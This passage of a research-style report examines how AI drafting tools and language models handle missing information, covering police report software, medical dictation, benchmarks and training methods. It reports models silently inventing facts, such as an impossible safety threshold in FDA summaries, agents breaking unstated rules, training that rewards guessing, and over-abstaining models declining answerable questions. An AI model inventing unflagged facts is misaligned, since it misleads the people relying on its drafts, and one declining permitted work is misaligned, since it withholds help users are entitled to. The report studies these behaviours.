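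It is unclear how often officers fill in the gaps and how often they delete them. Before the Oklahoma City police adopted Draft One, they had officers compare their own reports with AI versions. A detective told the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) that about half the time "no changes had to be made" and that the other drafts needed missing information added. If the drafts had gaps like those in Axon's sample, it is hard to see how half of them could have needed no changes. Perhaps many had no gaps, or the detective didn't count deleting one as a change.

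Axon (2025) describes a program in which a language model assesses how officers changed drafts before submitting them. Axon may therefore be able to count the instructions that officers deleted and sort them by whether the officer had to add a fact or a reason. That count would be more useful than the average number of words changed.

### Ratings of finished reports

Axon's study compared 59 narratives that officers wrote themselves with 59 they produced with Draft One. (Axon originally reported 120 narratives but corrected this to 118.) Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the narratives from 1 to 5 without being told which were which. Two experts rated each narrative.

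The Draft One reports scored significantly higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The difference in completeness (3.83 against 3.73) was not significant, and scores for neutrality and objectivity were about equal.

Axon sells the software and also selected the reports, which came from customers who had agreed to share their data. It filtered them by length and type of incident, so they may not represent ordinary use. The experts apparently saw only the text. If an officer had deleted the instruction to give the reason for a warning and added nothing, the experts would have read a smooth paragraph and might not have noticed that the reason was missing. The study therefore can't show whether the blanks worked, and the clearest improvements it found were in how polished the reports were.

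An independent study by Adams et al. had less favorable results. In it, 92 police supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, assessed 80 reports from a randomized trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, according to SmarterArticles, which gives the study's title as *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. The supervisors didn't know which reports these were, and their guesses were no better than chance.

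The supervisors found no reliable difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

The ACLU concludes that AI prose doesn't fool experienced police managers. This is hard to accept, because supervisors rated the AI-drafted reports lower but approved them at the same rate as the others. Still, they rejected nearly four in five reports, so they were not simply signing whatever they received. They may have been rejecting reports for faults that both kinds shared.

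The accuracy result is also fairly weak. It is based on 20 AI-assisted reports, was only just significant (*p* = 0.038) and measures how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the recordings. But this study is more relevant here than Axon's because it recorded whether supervisors would approve a report. It suggests that a supervisor's review can't be relied on to catch information an officer left out.

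Draft One also doesn't appear to save time. In *No man's hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department and found that officers with the software did not write reports faster. Adams says in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an interview with him and two other specialists, that about half of the officers who used it believed it had saved them time. The time an officer spends on seven gaps, some of them unnecessary, could be part of the reason, but the trial's result doesn't show how much it contributes.

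### Questions before the draft

Draft One's newer step, which suggests details to include, lets an officer supply information before there is a finished text to accept. Truleo, a competitor, also prompts for specific details. Its chief executive told the COPS Office that for a domestic call, the software prompts the officer to document any children, their names and birth dates, and any injuries.

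Police used such prompts before AI. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who took part in the RTI interview, wrote a one-page list of questions for officers taking reports of stolen cars. Quinn estimated that between a tenth and a fifth of those reports were false. Officers were to ask whether the owner could account for the keys, had recently been in an accident or was behind on payments. They needed to ask early because within a few days the owner would have had time to work out a story. For some of these questions, an officer who was first prompted by a blank in a report written after the visit would be asking too late.

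Adams thinks software that asks officers questions could be useful, particularly for catching common oversights like a missing phone number, but he knows of no evaluation of it. He also recommends that officers start with their own notes or outline, have the model turn these into a draft, and then edit every sentence. He argues that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers are likely to remember less about an incident if they only review a report.

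Asking first has a drawback in Draft One, which works the officer's answers into the narrative but does not store what the officer typed or dictated. The log shows only that the officer added something, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a sentence came from the recording, the officer's memory or the model. Stanley suggests that officers could instead record a spoken account for software to transcribe and tidy up, and the department could keep the audio. Every statement would then come from the officer, and a reader could check it against the audio.

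### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

In 2025, EFF found that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. When an officer copied the text into another records system and closed the window, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager said this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the draft, nobody could later tell whether the officer had deleted a gap or had never seen one.

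California has since changed this for its own police with SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, a report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The officer must sign to verify the facts, and the agency must keep the first draft, which an analysis for the California Legislature defines as the initial document "produced solely by AI". Agencies must also keep a record of who used AI and any footage involved, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*.

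Utah passed a law in March 2025 requiring police to give notice when they use AI to generate reports, according to CUNY's *Axon Trades Tasers for Tech in Software and AI Push* (2025). In Wyoming, three police departments were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, when no state law specifically required them to disclose it or keep the drafts, according to SmarterArticles. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any AI-assisted police narratives for the time being.

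A notice that AI helped write a report makes such reports easier to find, though it doesn't show a judge which sentences to question. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a notice, could identify more than 3,000 Draft One reports with a keyword search. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs.

The first draft is more informative because it contains the original gaps. Comparing it with the signed report shows whether the officer answered an instruction, deleted it or wrote something meaningless. Axon's software can now store these drafts, but the setting is off by default and saves only the version from before the officer started editing. Departments in states without a law like California's have to choose to turn the setting on.

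### Blanks in medical dictation

Medical transcriptionists type up recordings that physicians dictate. When they can't make out a word, their professional guidance has long been to leave a blank and flag it for the physician rather than guess. Suppose a physician dictates a dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, and the recording could be "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams. Fifty is a much more common dose, so a guess of fifty would probably be right. But the transcriptionist did not examine the patient, and a typed "50 mg" would look the same as a dose the transcriptionist had heard clearly.

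This blank is easier to fill than many in a policy or contract because the physician has already chosen the dose and only needs to confirm it.

Li Zhou and colleagues measured what human review adds to dictation in a 2018 study of 217 notes from two US health systems. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words |
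|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 |
| After the transcriptionist's review | 0.4 |
| After the physician signed it | 0.3 |

(The fall in clinically significant errors mentioned earlier comes from the same notes.)

Nearly all the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who could listen to the recording again while they read. The physicians corrected comparatively few errors, though few remained by then. The study did not isolate the effect of leaving blanks, so it is stronger evidence for giving reviewers the source and enough time than for leaving blanks. Speech recognition also makes fewer errors now than it did in 2016, when the physicians dictated these notes.

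### Required fields and alerts

Electronic health records contain deliberate gaps too. In Epic, a template can include a wildcard, written as three asterisks, wherever the clinician has to add something, as in "Return in \*\*\* weeks". The clinician can press a key to jump from one wildcard to the next, and the hospital can set the software to block signing of a note while any wildcard remains.

Blocking a signature until a field is filled doesn't ensure that anyone thought about the entry. In the catheter records described earlier, staff rarely entered a planned removal date even when the template had a field for it. If a hospital made that field compulsory, every record would have a date. Some of those dates would be real plans, but others would be entered only so the nurse could move on to the next patient.

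Research on drug alerts suggests that people dismiss more prompts when software interrupts them too often. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are justified because the alert is irrelevant to the patient, so these figures don't measure carelessness. But if most alerts are irrelevant, clinicians have good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

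Making it harder to continue changes behavior. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that nearly always stopped clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. However, the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A compulsory field in a policy is less likely to hurt anyone directly, but it can also block a reasonable exception that the software can't recognize.

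These studies are about warnings, which a clinician can dismiss without writing anything. A blank requires some text, which could make people think more or just lead them to write more filler. The alert studies therefore support leaving few blanks, but they can't show how many would be too many.

Software can also fill in the fields itself, as Axon's Form One does for police forms, but someone then has to check its answers. Techdirt quotes a *Forbes* investigation of the Lafayette police, in which one officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors. Other officers reported that Form One got names and license plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. These are also individual complaints, not timed tests. Still, an empty field would have shown the officers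 which details they needed to enter.

### What makes a gap useful

In the traffic stop draft, the method of measuring speed, the license check and the reason for the warning all need an answer. One question before drafting, such as "Did anything else happen that the recording doesn't show?", could replace the other four gaps. With three gaps left, the officer would have less reason to delete them automatically, and a supervisor could more easily notice one without a proper answer.

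A blank also works better if it identifies the decision. Unlike "[Add details]", the prompt "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]" shows the officer that there were two options and that someone may want to know why he chose one. In a contract, the prompt should also identify who decides, because the person editing the draft may have no authority to choose a liability cap. Nobody appears to have tested this advice with real users, but it follows from what a reader needs to know to fill the blank.

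If people couldn't delete gaps, they would have to write something even when they had nothing to add. But when they can delete gaps without a trace, as Draft One allows unless the department stores first drafts, a reader can't tell whether a question was unnecessary or the officer skipped it. It would be better to let the officer choose "not applicable" and keep that answer with the report. This takes no longer than deleting the text, and a defense lawyer could ask why the officer considered the reason for a search "not applicable".

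Keeping the first draft helps even if the software lacks that option. A sergeant could compare the drafts with the signed reports and see that an officer had deleted the instruction about warnings forty times in a month. The sergeant could ask the officer for the missing reasons, or ask the department to stop requesting them if nobody needs them.

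## Tests of AI models: do they ask, leave a blank or guess?

Draft One leaves gaps because Axon instructs its model to leave them. When a clinic manager asks a general assistant for a policy, the assistant usually has no such instructions, so the model's default behavior determines whether the manager gets a question, a blank or a guessed number. In tests that withhold part of a request, the results depend heavily on whether the model is told to look for what is missing.

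### A model with instructions to ask

*In With the Old* describes a small early experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Lauritsen and Westermann wrote requirements for three documents: a letter to a landlord about a problem in an apartment, a contract for the sale of goods, and an employment agreement whose wording was fixed except for five slots. For each document, they also wrote five flawed texts, most of which lacked required information.

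The model first compared a flawed text with the requirements and listed questions for the user. The researchers wrote answers, and the model used them to produce a corrected document.

| Document | Questions covered every missing element | Corrected document met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 100% | 100% |
| Sale contract | 80% | 80% |
| Employment agreement | 100% | 20% |

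(Each text counts for 20 percentage points.)

For one of the sale contracts, the seller's text said only that she was selling a car to Reed Thomas and that he would pick it up on December 20, 2024.

| The contract had to state | What the text contained | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| The seller and the buyer | Only the buyer's name | Asked for the seller's name |
| The specific item | "a car" | Asked which car (a 1999 Volkswagen) |
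| The price | Nothing | Asked ($475) |
| The date of the sale | Only a pick-up date | Used the pick-up date without asking |
| Who handles delivery | The buyer would pick up the car | Kept this |
| Who is responsible for defects | Nothing | Asked (sold "as-is") |

The corrected contract gives December 20 as both the date of the sale and the date the two people entered into the contract, which is a silent fill. The date may well be right, since people often pay for a cheap used car when they collect it. But if these two had agreed on the sale a week earlier, the contract date would be wrong, which could matter if someone damaged the car during that week.

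Lauritsen and Westermann rated all 15 corrected documents as free of made-up facts, including this one. They counted a fact as made up only if it was entirely new, and December 20 was already in the seller's text. Some embellishment also passed under this rule. A tenant had written only that a leak ruined a computer, and the model added in its letter that the computer was essential for personal and professional activities.

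The employment agreements scored badly mainly because the model asked too many questions. It asked about the start date and the number of seminar days, both of which the template had already fixed, and then changed the fixed wording to match the answers. A model that asks readily can reopen decisions people have already made. Other extra questions were useful. For example, when a buyer had to collect a bike within two weeks, the model asked what would happen if nobody collected it.

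The model had a list of requirements and an instruction to ask about each flaw, so the experiment measures whether it can ask about flaws, not whether it usually does. A manager who types "a record retention policy" gives the model no such list or instruction.

### A model with instructions to write

Before a company tests a new drug in people in the United States, it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summaries of its laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used software based on GPT-4 Turbo to draft these summaries for two drugs. The FDA had already cleared both applications with human-written summaries. Drafting took the software 3.7 hours for one drug and 2.6 hours for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours each by hand.

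The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, but 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design, such as the dosing schedule or the number of subjects in each group. The drafts always left out a required analysis of the dose formulations. Yet they gave buffer recipes and equipment specifications at length, which could make a summary look thorough to someone who didn't know what it should contain.

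The software also reported a "no observed adverse effect level" for test-tube studies. This safety threshold is the highest dose at which researchers see no harm in a living subject, so an experiment in a dish can't produce one. The model may have added it because summaries of safety studies usually include one. The threshold is an invented fact, but models probably fill many gaps in the same way without telling the reader.

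Eser and colleagues report that the drafts had no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to accept because their own definition of a critical error includes a wrongly attributed safety threshold and a missing dose formulation analysis. One person scored the drafts, and the researchers worked for the software vendor and the drug company. They suggest making the software check for mandatory fields. That could catch the missing analysis, but it could also lead a model to fill in a value where the study has none.

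### How often models ask on their own

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, the newest from 2025, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

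The evidence that the models could recognize ambiguous questions is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Many of them also labeled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments may just reflect a tendency to report ambiguity when asked about it.

The models asked questions even less often when they also received relevant passages from Wikipedia, although the passages made their answers more accurate. If the same happens with office documents, a manager who attaches the old policy and the state law may get fewer questions, even though neither document contains the owners' decision.

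Newer research agents ask somewhat more. Wen and colleagues, who removed details from research questions, also sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked the user something, stated an assumption or did neither. The last two correspond roughly to a flagged fill and a silent fill. These are the results for the vaguest version of each question:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
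|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

(The ranges cover three collections of research questions.)

When the team removed only the limits on a question's scope, such as a time period or a group of patients, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in fewer than 2% of cases. Many everyday requests probably resemble this milder version, in which the question still looks complete.

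*AM-Bench* shows that the kind of missing information matters a great deal. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input.

| Missing from the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Runs that finished the task | Runs that kept to the task's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
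| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs. Without a goal, an agent can't get far, so it has a reason to ask. When the instructions left out a rule, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke the missing rule. The agents could hardly have guessed some of these rules, so the last row is not evidence of disobedience. Something similar can happen when a model drafts a policy, because it can reach the last page without anyone having decided who may grant exceptions.

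The harness can matter more than the model. When instructions were incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in one harness and 3% in another. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a model's test score applies to the product it is buying.

Agents also tend to ask late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 incomplete office tasks with a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work and Claude asked halfway through. By then, an agent may already have built several guesses into its output.

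None of these rates shows whether the agents asked the right questions. In Kingsland, ChatGPT asked the city manager which document to write next but not how much the fee should be. *When and What to Ask* (2026) addresses this by listing the details missing from each request. The user reveals a detail only if the model asks for it, so irrelevant questions don't help.

### Declining to answer and leaving a blank

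Other tests measure *abstention*, or declining to answer questions that have no supportable answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combined 20 datasets and found that even the best models struggled to abstain. Additional training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) helped. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that each dataset also contains answerable questions, so a model can't score well by declining everything.

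Models can learn to decline too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that had additional training to abstain. After that training, one model declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Before the training, it had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions it now declined. A model like this might draft a policy that leaves the date format blank as well as the retention period.

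Abstention is also cruder than a visible gap, because a model that abstains gives no answer, while a good draft could be complete except for one bracketed blank. None of these benchmarks appears to score such a draft. The tests in which a user replies also hardly cover decisions that nobody has made yet, so they don't show whether a model would leave those blank.

### Why training can reward guessing

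Developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly.

A rater choosing between three clean pages of policy and the question "How long do the owners want to keep records?" can judge the pages immediately but can't see the better policy the question might have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore prefer complete answers that presume too much, and that models learn to guess as a result.

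They present this as speculation, but an example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) fits it. A user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One response was a finished program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge scoring the responses for helpfulness preferred the finished program, although the program was wrong.

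Training can reward guessing even when no human rates the answers. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while asking a question earns none. This may explain why reasoning training, which often rewards correct final answers, made models worse at abstaining.

Standard tests also favor answering over asking. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to look for underspecified questions in several widely used benchmarks. The share ranged from about 16% in one benchmark to more than 50% in another. The benchmarks still have a set answer for each of these questions, so a model that asked "Which championship?" would presumably be marked wrong. Developers who want a high score therefore have little reason to teach a model to ask.

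### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues changed what the training rewards. They took questions with several acceptable answers and simulated a different user for each answer. If the model asked a clarifying question, every simulated user replied, and the model then gave each one a final answer. The training favored whichever first response, a clarifying question or a direct answer, satisfied the most users in the end. In a tie, the direct answer won, to discourage needless questions.

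These are the results for one of the models, Llama 3. The score measures how well its final answers matched what the users wanted.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 24.8 |
| Learned to ask from examples | 31.5 |
| Same, plus training on ratings of single responses | 30.9 |
| Same, plus training on the outcome of the conversation | 36.5 |

Training on single responses slightly lowered the score here, though it helped another model, Llama 2. Training on the outcome helped all three models the team tested.

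The three versions that learned to ask did so every time. The team also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering, and these were less successful. The Llama 2 version had learned to ask better questions, but its choices about when to ask matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The models were small, and all the users were simulated.

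Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to writing documents and tested it with people. During training, they simulated the next few turns after each possible response. They scored the conversation on how well the result matched the user's goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was.

In the test, 201 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three versions of a small model. People who used the specially trained version were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the ordinary one. One participant praised the trained version for "making you think of things you never thought of". This is the most encouraging result for open decisions, because a useful question can reveal a choice the user didn't know about.

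The model still asked for clarification when it didn't need to. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions and about 28% of clear ones, compared with about 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. At least with these methods, a developer who wants a model to make fewer unflagged guesses may have to accept some unnecessary questions.

### Developers' rules for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and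 ask where appropriate.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a version organized around five values. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation and to stay faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they are unsure of and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. They should also use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants.

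These aims can conflict when a model drafts a policy. If the assistant remembers that the manager's previous clinic kept records for seven years, "seven" becomes a better guess, but the current owners still haven't chosen it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the advice about assumptions and questions probably still holds. Whether to ask or assume is often a difficult case, though, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

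Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to pose the question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. In a document, Claude can do this by filling in a gap and flagging what it filled in.

### The case for a stated assumption

Many people ask for a draft because they want something to react to. A manager may not realize that a retention policy needs a rule about exceptions until they see one on the page, and a list of ten questions before the first draft could make them give up. If the model fills in an answer and flags it, the manager can keep going, and the flagged answer takes seconds to read.

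The *CollabLLM* user study gives some evidence of the drawbacks of asking questions. By the study's figures, people who used the ordinary model with an added instruction to ask follow-up questions took about 6% longer than people who used it without the instruction. One of the people given the model with the instruction complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

A stated assumption can still be wrong. Wen and colleagues found that in three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the loss, since agents may do so mostly when a question is especially vague. In one case, the team replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus", and the agent said it would cover two kinds of fungal structure. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but a reader who had the original species in mind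 could see what had gone wrong and ask again.

Correcting that assumption means repeating the research, but the clinic's owners can change "ten" to "five" in a moment. A stated assumption therefore works best for a choice that affects only a line or two. If the manager's request could mean patient records or employee records, the assistant should ask which before it writes three pages.

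## When a draft should leave a gap: the costs compared

A visible gap always takes somebody's time. An unmarked guess does no harm if it is right, but may do a great deal if it is wrong and nobody notices. The choice depends on how likely that is, and on how the harm would compare with the time a gap takes. Software designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they built programs that offered help unprompted.

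### When software should act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to put an appointment in their calendar. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether they wanted one, or did nothing.

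Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| What LookOut does | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fills one in | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If *q* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, filling one in is worth *q* on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2*q*, and doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.7*q*. Doing nothing is best when *q* is below about 33%, asking is best from there to 75%, and filling in the appointment is best above 75%. Asking is never the best choice when the user's wishes are certain, but it avoids the worst outcomes when they are unclear.

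The thresholds depend on the situation. If users could easily dismiss an unwanted appointment, so that filling one in was worth 0.4 instead of 0, LookOut should fill in the appointment whenever *q* was above 50%.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A policy that is complete except for one blank follows the same principle.

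LookOut showed people its guess before they saved it, and most people would notice a meeting on the wrong day. In a document, they are much less likely to notice a plausible retention period that nobody chose. A reader can also delete a gap or type anything into it. A rule for documents therefore has to account for both the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong guess and the chance that somebody handles a gap carelessly.

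### A rule for one open decision

The table applies such a rule to two choices in the clinic's retention policy, using illustrative numbers. A fill counts as wrong if the owners would have chosen something else after considering it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Retention period | Date format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the fill is wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *d* | Chance that review catches a wrong fill | 0.3 | 0.3 |
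| *L* | Loss if a wrong fill survives | $5,000 | $5 |
| *r* | Cost of repairing a wrong fill that review catches | $20 | $1 |
| *c* | Cost of completing a gap | $30 | $3 |
| *g* | Chance that somebody deletes a gap or fills it carelessly | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a silent fill, the clinic loses money only if the guess is wrong. It then pays *r* if review catches the mistake and *L* if it doesn't. With a gap, the clinic always pays *c*, and it also risks losing *L* if somebody is careless. A gap is therefore better when

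*p*[(1 − *d*)*L* + *dr*] > *c* + *gL*

For the retention period, a silent fill costs 0.2 × (0.7 × $5,000 + 0.3 × $20), or about $701 on average. A gap costs $30 + 0.01 × $5,000, or $80, so the draft should leave a gap. For the date format, a silent fill costs about $1.14 and a gap about $3.05, so the model should pick a format, even though its guess is more likely to be wrong.

The result for the retention period doesn't depend on the exact value of *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, the model would have to guess correctly about 98% of the time for a silent fill to be the better choice. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment reached 87%.

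The result depends much more on *g*, the chance of carelessness. If *g* rises above about 0.13, the gap becomes worse than the silent fill. That could easily happen where people can delete a placeholder as quickly as police officers can in Draft One. However, the formula puts gaps at a disadvantage by treating every careless entry as wrong. Someone who types "ten" without thinking may be right as often as the model. In that case the last term becomes *gpL*, and the gap stays better until *g* reaches about two thirds.

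### Why unimportant gaps are harmful

An unnecessary gap takes time to fill, and it can also make people less careful with the gaps that matter. Suppose a draft has a blank for the retention period, and the model adds one for the date format. Even if the second blank took no time to fill, it could save the clinic at most $1.14. If it also made the manager slightly more careless with the first blank, raising *g* by one in 4,000, the expected loss there would grow by $1.25, which is more than the second blank could save.

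Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people become careless as the number of gaps grows. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with chatbots, warns that showing every choice could overwhelm them and hide the decisions that matter most. It recommends showing the choices that materially affect the result and letting people open the rest. A draft policy could similarly leave three gaps in the text and list minor assumptions at the end.

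### Better guesses with less checking

A more accurate model lowers the expected cost of a silent fill, but by less if people also check its work less, as they did in several of the experiments on reviewers. The table shows the expected cost of a silent fill for the retention period.

| Chance that the fill is wrong | Chance that review catches it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | $701 |
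| 10% | 30% | $351 |
| 10% | 5% | $475 |
| 15% | 0% | $750 |

The model in the last row makes a quarter fewer mistakes than the one in the first, but the clinic is worse off because nobody checks. A gap still costs $80 in each case, unless the better model also makes people more careless about filling gaps.

With the original 20% error rate, review would have to catch more than 92% of the wrong fills to make the gap unnecessary. If it caught all of them, a silent fill would cost only $4 on average.

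### What a question is worth

Newer research applies Horvitz's approach to language models by estimating the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result would improve if the model heard the answer to a question before acting. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model generates possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve its choice. It asks the question only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

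This is better than asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, because the same doubt matters more in some tasks than in others. In one test, identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10, so a question that improved the odds by the same amount was worth ten times as much in the medical task. Across four kinds of task and several penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

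Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also account for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. A draft then serves partly as a question, because the user's reaction shows what they wanted. When simulated users could make corrections, the method asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall. On a separate set of household tasks without corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it could learn from examples of other users. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily give better results.

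In the test with corrections, the standard simulated user objected whenever an answer missed what they wanted. That amounts to a catch rate close to 100%, which explains why acting first worked so well. Every user in the tests also had a preference for the model to discover, but the clinic's owners may not have one yet. A question can still be useful if it prompts the manager to consult them, but the owners will then need time to decide.

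### Four ways to handle an open decision

A draft can do more than guess or leave a blank.

| Option | Example in the clinic's policy | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Is this for patient records or employee records?" | The answer changes much of the document | The user gives up, or answers for somebody else |
| Leave a gap | "[Owners to decide] years" | A wrong guess is expensive and somebody can get the answer | Somebody deletes the gap or types anything |
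| Flag a fill | "Ten years [assumed; owners to confirm]" | The guess is usually right and easy to change | The reader accepts it without thinking |
| Offer alternatives | "[Five years, the state minimum / ten years, AHIMA's recommendation / other]" | There are a few realistic answers that the reader may not know | The right answer isn't on the list |

Asking first interrupts the user before they have seen a draft. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier experiments in which people's results depended on when they were interrupted. A gap avoids this problem because the reader can deal with it when they reach that line.

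Flagging a fill can be cheaper than leaving a gap if the flag makes people check. Suppose considering a flagged "ten years" takes $5 of the manager's time. By the same arithmetic as before, the flagged fill costs less than the gap only if readers catch at least 93% of the wrong guesses. If the manager has to call the owners anyway, at the same $30 it costs to complete the gap, the figure rises to about 95%. For a choice with less at stake, such as how often staff review the policy, a flag can be worthwhile even if readers catch far fewer of the wrong guesses.

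*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI system write a rough draft, mark its uncertainties in comments and leave the key decisions to the user. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) describes a more formal version for medical images. The system would draft its impressions from findings that have supporting evidence or that a radiologist has confirmed, flag unsupported claims and give the source of each passage. Both papers describe designs, so they don't show how many incorrectly filled gaps people would catch.

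Flags also have to stay visible for as long as somebody needs them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that showed suggestions in gray until the writer accepted them, and acknowledges that accepted AI text looked the same as the writer's own. That is fine if the writer had the authority to accept the text. But if the manager accepts "ten years" just to tidy the page, the owners receive a draft without a flag.

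People's reasons for their decisions are particularly unsuitable for flagged guesses. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI tools that software developers want, participants said that systems should leave a placeholder or ask for input when evidence is missing, and shouldn't present an inferred reason as fact. A developer can often tell from a program what it does, but not why a colleague chose that design. Similarly, an AI drafting a police report may not be able to tell why the officer gave a warning instead of a citation. A plausible guess may still influence what the officer writes even if it is flagged, so a blank is safer.

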